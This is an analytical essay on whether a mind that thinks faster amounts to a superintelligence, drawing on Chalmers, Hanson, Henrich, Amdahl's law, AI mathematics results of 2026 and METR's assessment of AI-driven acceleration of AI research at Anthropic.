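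Yudkowsky is more optimistic about fast thinkers in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). People on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 notice stars changing brightness in a pattern. The pattern turns out to be a message from beings outside their universe, who think far more slowly than they do. Because they have years to study each part of the message, they learn a great deal about the physics of the other world from very little data. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

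The story makes it believable that people waste most of the evidence they see. But its heroes are a whole civilisation of unusually intelligent people, so speed is far from their only advantage. The falling apple example depends even less on speed. At 30 frames per second, a person running a million times faster would have over nine hours to study each frame. Yet people had watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone thought of general relativity.

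In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished between a speed explosion, in which fast machines design faster ones, and an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Suppose that designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of the machines they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so the total is

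2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The designers would complete the 20 doublings needed for a million-fold speed-up about two minutes before the four years were up. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, and the last few would require a factory that could make new chips in minutes.

Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. A speed explosion alone would produce minds exactly as good as the original designers, only much faster. He also considered a case in which each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, so that both speed and intelligence grow without limit within four years. He assumed the 10% gain separately from the doubled speed, so a defender of the reduction would have to show that the gain comes from the speed.

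The economist Robin Hanson made detailed predictions about fast human minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by brain emulations. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. Emulations would become less flexible with experience, as people do, so employers would replace them with fresh copies of younger minds after about a subjective century. At a million times normal speed, employers would have to do this about once an hour. This would avoid the loss of flexibility, but each replacement would inherit only the knowledge its predecessor had written down or taught it.

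Hanson thinks the economy could double in size every month or so. That growth depends on employers making vast numbers of copies of their best workers, and on those copies specialising and trading with each other. So he is describing a collective superintelligence made up of speed superintelligences, and we can't infer from his scenario what one fast mind would achieve.

### Direct and indirect reach

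Bostrom distinguished a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first creating another kind of mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others.

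This seems plausible for a fast person with access to computers. In less than nine hours of outside time, they could spend a thousand subjective years on AI research and perhaps build a mind better than their own. Vinge's fast dog could not do this, so the mind being sped up must already be able to invent things.

Even if Bostrom is right, quality would not reduce to speed, because the better mind could owe its advantage to its method, as a better chess program can. The practical claim would still get some support, since people would only have had to add speed to the original mind. How much support depends on whether one mind could do a thousand years of research alone.

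### One mind or many?

The world had nearly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, according to UNESCO. One person thinking a million times faster would put in about a ninth as many years of thought as all of them together.

The fast person might have an advantage over a community. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that science wastes most of its effort because researchers can't keep up with each other's discoveries. By this commenter's count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Someone who knew all the results would avoid much of this waste. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, blamed the decline on the difficulty of the remaining problems. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but each later one was harder than the last. A fast mind would face the same difficulty. The first commenter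 never showed the count in the discussion, so it is impossible to say how much each explanation contributes.

A more serious doubt is whether a person could work out alone what communities have learned over centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected evidence on this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it removes most of the enzyme, but the explorers didn't follow it fully and probably died partly of vitamin deficiency. Nobody knew about vitamins in 1861, so it's hard to see how faster thinking would have saved Burke and Wills.

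In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows. They had a strong reason to reinvent the kayak and knew that it was possible, but they went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. A human mind running a million times faster could do forty years of thinking in about 21 minutes, but if it did no better than the survivors, it would still not know how to make a kayak.

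Henrich had proposed a model of such losses in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies typically fall short by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread β, and a few lucky learners surpass their teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln P),

where P is the number of learners. If α is nine times β, the average rises only if P is above e^(9 − 0.577), or about 4,550. In a smaller group, the skill declines. Speeding up everyone in the group would only make them lose it sooner.

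Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich concluded that the population was too small to maintain its skills.

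Other researchers disagree. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that how elaborate people's tools are depends mainly on how risky their food supply is. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to stop fishing, because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and found little support for a link between population size and the complexity of a culture. Henrich and colleagues disputed that conclusion. The Greenland case is more convincing than the Tasmanian one, because the Inuit there clearly hadn't given up kayaks by choice: they took them up again as soon as someone showed them how.

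The people in Henrich's model copy each other but don't reason, so it doesn't show what a fast thinker would discover. Someone who works alone also doesn't have to pass skills on to children, but they do forget. After a few subjective centuries, their early notes would be about as unfamiliar to them as a stranger's. One outside year would amount to 25,000 forty-year careers in a row, each starting from the previous one's notes and with the same blind spots. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and with more time he might have written more.

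A library would help with the blind spots and remove most of the need to rediscover things. In 1912 Albert Einstein needed a way to describe curved space for his theory of gravity. His friend Marcel Grossmann told him that Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry in the 1850s. With a library, a fast Einstein could have found Riemann's work himself instead of having to invent the geometry.

### Speed and numbers in AI mathematics

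The closest thing so far to a sped-up human with a library is AI in mathematics, where systems trained on most of the published literature work quickly and in large numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which people gave AI agents the method beforehand. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents in rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents started from a blueprint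 of the human proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, Axiom's system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

People had already done one part of this work, which allows a rough comparison with the agents. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people took six years to put the Feit–Thompson theorem into a form that a computer could check. The original proof of that theorem is 255 pages long. At the same rate, 15,000 pages would take about 5,300 person-years. If Axiom ran 50 agents for 24 days, that is 3.3 agent-years, which makes each agent about 1,600 times as productive as a person.

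That figure overstates the agents' speed. Many of the 15 people probably worked part-time, while the agents didn't have to sleep, so the ratio per hour of work may be only in the low hundreds. If the agents also wrote at about 12 times the speed of speech, as OpenAI's did, much of the remaining advantage must come from something else. They probably knew Lean and the relevant mathematics so well that they seldom had to look anything up, which saved time by reducing the number of steps.

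A similar project at Tsinghua University shows how much adding agents can help. Its proof of another part of the classification, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, contains 30,298 mathematical statements. The longest chain of statements that each depend on the one before has 458. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times faster than one agent (30,298 / 458). In practice, Han reports, running tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster. The gain was smaller partly because the system worked one at a time on changes that could affect the whole proof.

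OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

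The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the 88 hours they took to find the proof. A person talking nonstop would need about 1,160 years to say as much. The difference in output per hour comes from the number of agents, which contributed a factor of 10,000, and their speed, which contributed a factor of about 12. No single line of reasoning can have been much longer than 13 million tokens, or roughly what someone could say in six months of eight-hour working days.

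In the same 88 hours, a person running a million times faster would have had about 10,000 years to think. If time were all that mattered, a good mathematician with that speed-up should also have been able to find the proof, provided they kept careful notes and didn't burn out.

Most of the year's results needed far fewer agents. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They estimate that the average result took about three hours and 1 to 20 million tokens. At 41 tokens per second per agent, producing that many tokens in three hours would take 2 to 45 agents.

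### Knowledge and new methods

The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". People who worked on either problem could have used the trick, but they would have had to know about papers in a distant field and see that those papers were relevant, as Swanson did with fish oil.

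OpenAI's October release also includes a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof introduces a new technique for counting primes, but Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. It is hard to separate broad knowledge from a new method here, because a way to make two methods work together is itself a new method.

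In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that AI's results were generally counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. That would fit the view that AI succeeds by searching quickly and knowing a lot. But the claim about counterexamples hasn't held up. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples also made up 21% of OpenAI's October results.

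Some of the techniques were also new enough for people to learn from. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week people had adapted the model's central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that all 372 of the October papers contain "clever new ideas", and he expects that mathematicians who understood these ideas could do many new things with them.

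Axiom's project needed a few new methods. The agents found 34 notable departures from the published proof that needed resolving. The most serious involved a 1986 argument by John Walter, which relied on a claim that is false for one group. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem, which built on a theory Solomon published in 1976. The new theorem therefore combined an AI system's work with human ideas that were already 50 years old.

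People disagree about where the method for the Navier–Stokes proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI started only after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If the agents started with a hint about which approach would work, it could have saved them a lot of searching, and the 88 hours would overstate what they could do alone.

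The origin of the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced in November, is better documented. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He then guided Anthropic's model Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude supplied many of the later steps, including some that amazed him. Alpöge's timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends 41 days later. The proof therefore drew on at least one other group's result, as well as Alpöge's plan and steps that Claude invented.

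Alpöge is our only source for who contributed what, and his employer makes Claude. The proof itself is not in doubt. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

Speed explains little of the progress since 2023, though we can't tell from the records exactly how much came from speed, the number of copies, knowledge or method. GPT-4 could write tens of tokens per second, OpenAI could have run thousands of copies of it, and it had read a large share of the mathematical literature. But it got 41% of three-digit multiplications wrong, and ten thousand copies of it would not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Newer models are better at combining facts, which a defender of the reduction could count as integration,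 but they have also learned better ways to work on a problem.

Speed and large numbers of agents weren't enough to solve every problem in 2026 either. According to totals Willison quotes, OpenAI's agents wrote another 170 billion tokens on other problems. These included P versus NP, the still unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

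## How much would the outside world slow a fast mind down?

Mathematics suits a fast thinker unusually well because a proof needs no laboratory, but most other work involves waiting. On 11 January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and two days later Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. A mind running a million times faster could have saved those two days and the weeks people later spent on planning and review. It would still have waited for the main trial, in which 30,000 volunteers got two injections four weeks apart and researchers planned to compare the vaccine and placebo groups once about 150 people had fallen ill.

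### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the other parts unchanged. If thought takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the project finishes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times sooner. Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 days, 80 for thinking and 20 for waiting while cells grow. With a thousandfold speed-up, the thinking takes just under two hours, but the cells still take 20 days, so the project finishes only about five times sooner.

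| Share of time that is thought | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, speeding up the thinking can make the whole project at most 1 / (1 − p) times as fast. The limit on what many copies of a mind can do has the same form.

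Katja Grace gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*, from her reading group on Bostrom's book. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, the improvement also helps its own staff make the next one. But staff who spend only 0.5% of their working hours on searches would save about 0.05% of their time. To make them nearly 10% more productive, Google would have to speed up almost everything they do.

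Amdahl's law describes how soon one project finishes. While the cells grow for 20 days, a biologist who thinks a thousand times faster has 55 years of thinking time, enough to plan many other projects. With enough laboratories, they could run these projects at once and finish far more than five times as much work per year, though each project would still take at least 20 days.

### Thinking more to wait less

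The waiting time also depends on which experiments someone chooses. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and a test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time could take 1,023 days. A researcher could instead find the infected sample in ten days by testing a mixture of drops from half the samples, then repeating this with whichever half contains the virus.

With a little more thought, someone could run all ten tests on the same day. They would label the samples with ten-digit binary numbers from 0 to 1,023. The first mixture would contain every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, in order, would give the number of the infected sample. This works only if the test can detect the virus in a mixture of 512 samples. The test itself would still take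 a day, however much thought went into planning it.

Planning like this helps a fast thinker more than a slow one. Suppose the biologist could cut the 20 days of waiting to two, but only by thinking ten times as much. At normal speed this would make the project much longer, because the thinking would take 800 days. With a thousandfold speed-up the thinking takes less than a day, so the project takes 2.8 days, a 36-fold speed-up instead of a fivefold one.

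Money can shorten delays too. Vaccines used to take around ten years to develop. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages of their trials and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Recruiting more volunteers would also have let the trials reach 150 infections sooner, but it wouldn't have shortened the four weeks between injections.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

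Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that people who expect AI to transform the world overnight forget these delays. He calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, in The Technium, describes a scenario in which a new AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then orders proteins by courier and has a working nanodevice days later.

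Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting more requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly also argues that physicists who were a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The history of the Higgs boson supports him, since physicists predicted the particle in 1964 and a collider didn't detect it until 2012.

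Protein folding has turned out to be an awkward example for Kelly. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which can take months or years for a single protein. The program replaced a great many experiments, but only because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century.

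Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and hopes the speedup would be significant. He argues convincingly that a transformation wouldn't happen in a day, but we can't tell from his argument whether progress would become twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six by seven pixels and contained about 168 bits. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had already learned his face from much better pictures and only had to recall it. People know roughly 5,000 faces, and picking out one of them takes only about 12 bits.

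The reply also lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, for example, but the first historic flight was in 1783. This counts against Kelly, because slow experiments didn't cause the delay. But it is poor evidence that faster thinking would have helped, since millions of people had thousands of years to think of a balloon and didn't.

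*Think Twice* says researchers can speed up experimental work by running experiments more quickly, making them more efficient, doing many at once or choosing more useful ones. It guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than usual during the Second World War, and credits the war with radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons, among other inventions. That overstates the war's effect, since radar worked by 1935 and the first jet flew just before the fighting began. The atomic bomb is a better example. Nobody knew which way of producing the material for it would work, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors for making plutonium at the same time. Its scientists thought no faster than before, but they had enough money that they didn't have to wait for one method to fail before trying the next.

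Extra effort doesn't always help so much. Grace chose to study renewable energy before she knew what the data would show. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little connection between funding and several measures of technical progress.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated how much AI could speed up biology. He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a bit more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei listed five things that could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the slowness of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, restrictions imposed by people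 and their laws, and the laws of physics. He expected these limits to matter a great deal at first, and less over time as AI found ways around them.

Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and worked 10 to 100 times faster than people. He predicted they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup means about a tenth of the time biological research now takes is spent on waiting that even these AIs couldn't avoid.

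He based the figure partly on how biologists have made their biggest discoveries. A small number of discoveries account for much of the progress, and people could often have made them earlier. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in bacteria in 1987, but nobody showed how to use the system to edit genes until 25 years later. More good ideas per year would therefore help even if experiments took just as long.

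Even a fast mind would have to wait for patients to try its treatments, but Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs hardly work. Trials do need more patients when a drug's effect is small. If 50% of patients recover without a drug and 55% with it, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 90% recover with the drug, they need about 17. So an AI that found much better drugs would need much smaller trials to show that they worked.

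Small trials can't rule out rare side effects, though. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. And to test whether a drug prevents dementia 20 years later, they have to wait 20 years or find an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it. Amodei's tenfold figure seems a reasonable guess for biology as a whole, but progress on some diseases could be much slower.

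### How much room is there for better thinking?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better thinking would help so much, even in tasks that involve no waiting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that human biology holds people back in relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess. In most work, people already have tools and colleagues to make up for their limitations, and the remaining errors come largely from chance. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

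It is easy to see why chance limits forecasters. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, someone who says 70% will score on average

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60% will score 0.22. A perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than a fairly good one, and thinking for another thousand years wouldn't help.

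But the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. If obscure local reports would raise the probability from 70% to 95%, anyone who found and understood them could get an average score of 0.0475. We can't tell from the formula how close people already are to the best possible score.

Speed is useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A forecast that takes ten hours of thought would take 36 seconds with a thousandfold speed-up, so a fast forecaster could answer many questions that nobody has time for now. AI's results in mathematics show that human limits mattered more there than Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument suggests. They could fairly reply that mathematics, like chess, involves no luck and no waiting.

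They also expect people to take a long time to put AI to use. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. An engineer who thought a million times faster could have drawn the new floor plans in a moment, but most owners would still have waited until their old factories wore out.

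### When thought has to wait for computers

Such delays should slow AI research less, because its experiments run on computers and an AI company can use its newest model immediately. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work and might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

However, the experiments need a lot of computing power. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train models with it, which can occupy many expensive chips for days or weeks. Economists would describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A standard one is

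Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is the amount of useful research, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The halves mean the two inputs are equally important at present. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, as when researchers can mostly work out an answer instead of running an experiment. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like planes and pilots. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL).

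A speed-up of thought multiplies L and leaves K unchanged. The table shows how many times as much research would get done:

| Elasticity (σ) | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The top row matches the top row of the first table because this production function is Amdahl's law when the elasticity is one half. When the elasticity σ is below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ / (1 − σ)), which rises very quickly as σ approaches 1 and reaches 512 at σ = 0.9. A small error in estimating the elasticity can therefore greatly change the forecast.

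Economists usually estimate σ from how firms respond to prices. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing, and firms then use four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, it is about one half. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that computing power and labour were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for the size of the best current AI models.

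The second model makes sense if researchers have to test ideas at full scale. A company with ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many small experiments. But if the best AI models have also become ten times more expensive to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Some ideas work in small experiments but fail at full scale, so the truth may lie between the two models. The data cover too few years to show much more, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023.

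*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI can help research. Greater efficiency lets a company do more AI research with the same chips. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If tasks are complements, this works much like Amdahl's law, where efficiency raises s, the speed-up on the tasks AI can do, and capability raises p, the share of the work those tasks make up. When AI can do 80% of the work a thousand times faster, doubling that speed barely changes the overall speed, but learning to do half of the remaining tasks almost doubles it. Faster thinking alone improves only efficiency. The paper leaves experiments out of its model but notes that they could also limit progress.

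Fast thinking also requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the computing power that runs the AI researchers as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, experiments and the training of new models. A company with a fixed number of chips has fewer left for experiments if it uses more of them to make its AI think faster.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment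 but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low.

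METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers can't check most of its reasons. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so outsiders know that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead but don't know why.

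The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from the same training method a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main cause now. The next year or two should help settle this. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, but if the cause was a single change of method, progress should stay at its new rate.

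### Ten times faster thinking, twice the progress

If METR is right, researchers' work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, and the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. To double the total while computing power grows as before, the methods have to improve three times as fast, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

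Improving the methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside, which is almost exactly a speed-up in the sense used here. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

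We can't infer the elasticity from Cotra's tenfold figure, because she assumed an elasticity of 1 to calculate it. Anthropic's staff have a more independent number. They informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. People are not very good at judging this. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. But if we accept the 12, the production function predicts 1.8 times as much research with an elasticity of 0.5, 2.9 with 0.8 and 3.5 with 1. Cotra's range of two to three fits 0.8 at least as well as 1. So Anthropic's results so far are compatible with either a ceiling of 16 or no ceiling.

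Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though its computing power didn't start growing faster, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He had always found it more plausible that computing power would become a limit somewhat later, and METR's result doesn't rule that out.

Even without a ceiling, progress will keep accelerating only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) measures this with a number r, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient. The same chips can then do 2.3 times as much AI research, more than the doubling that produced the gain, so the next gain comes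 sooner. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress gradually slows. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited data. Chalmers's speed explosion similarly assumes that each doubling takes the designers no more work than the last.

Forecasters still disagree about how long such a feedback loop would last. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project three weeks after METR published its study. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He mainly doubts whether AI could keep improving itself many times over with fixed computing power and data.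 Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably take over the whole research process in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil doubts that something like ten years of progress could happen in six months, which is 20 times the normal rate. If progress is proportional to research effort and the elasticity is 1, researchers would have to think 400 times faster to reach that rate. If the elasticity is 0.8, no speed-up would be enough with the same computers unless the AI also learned more from each experiment.
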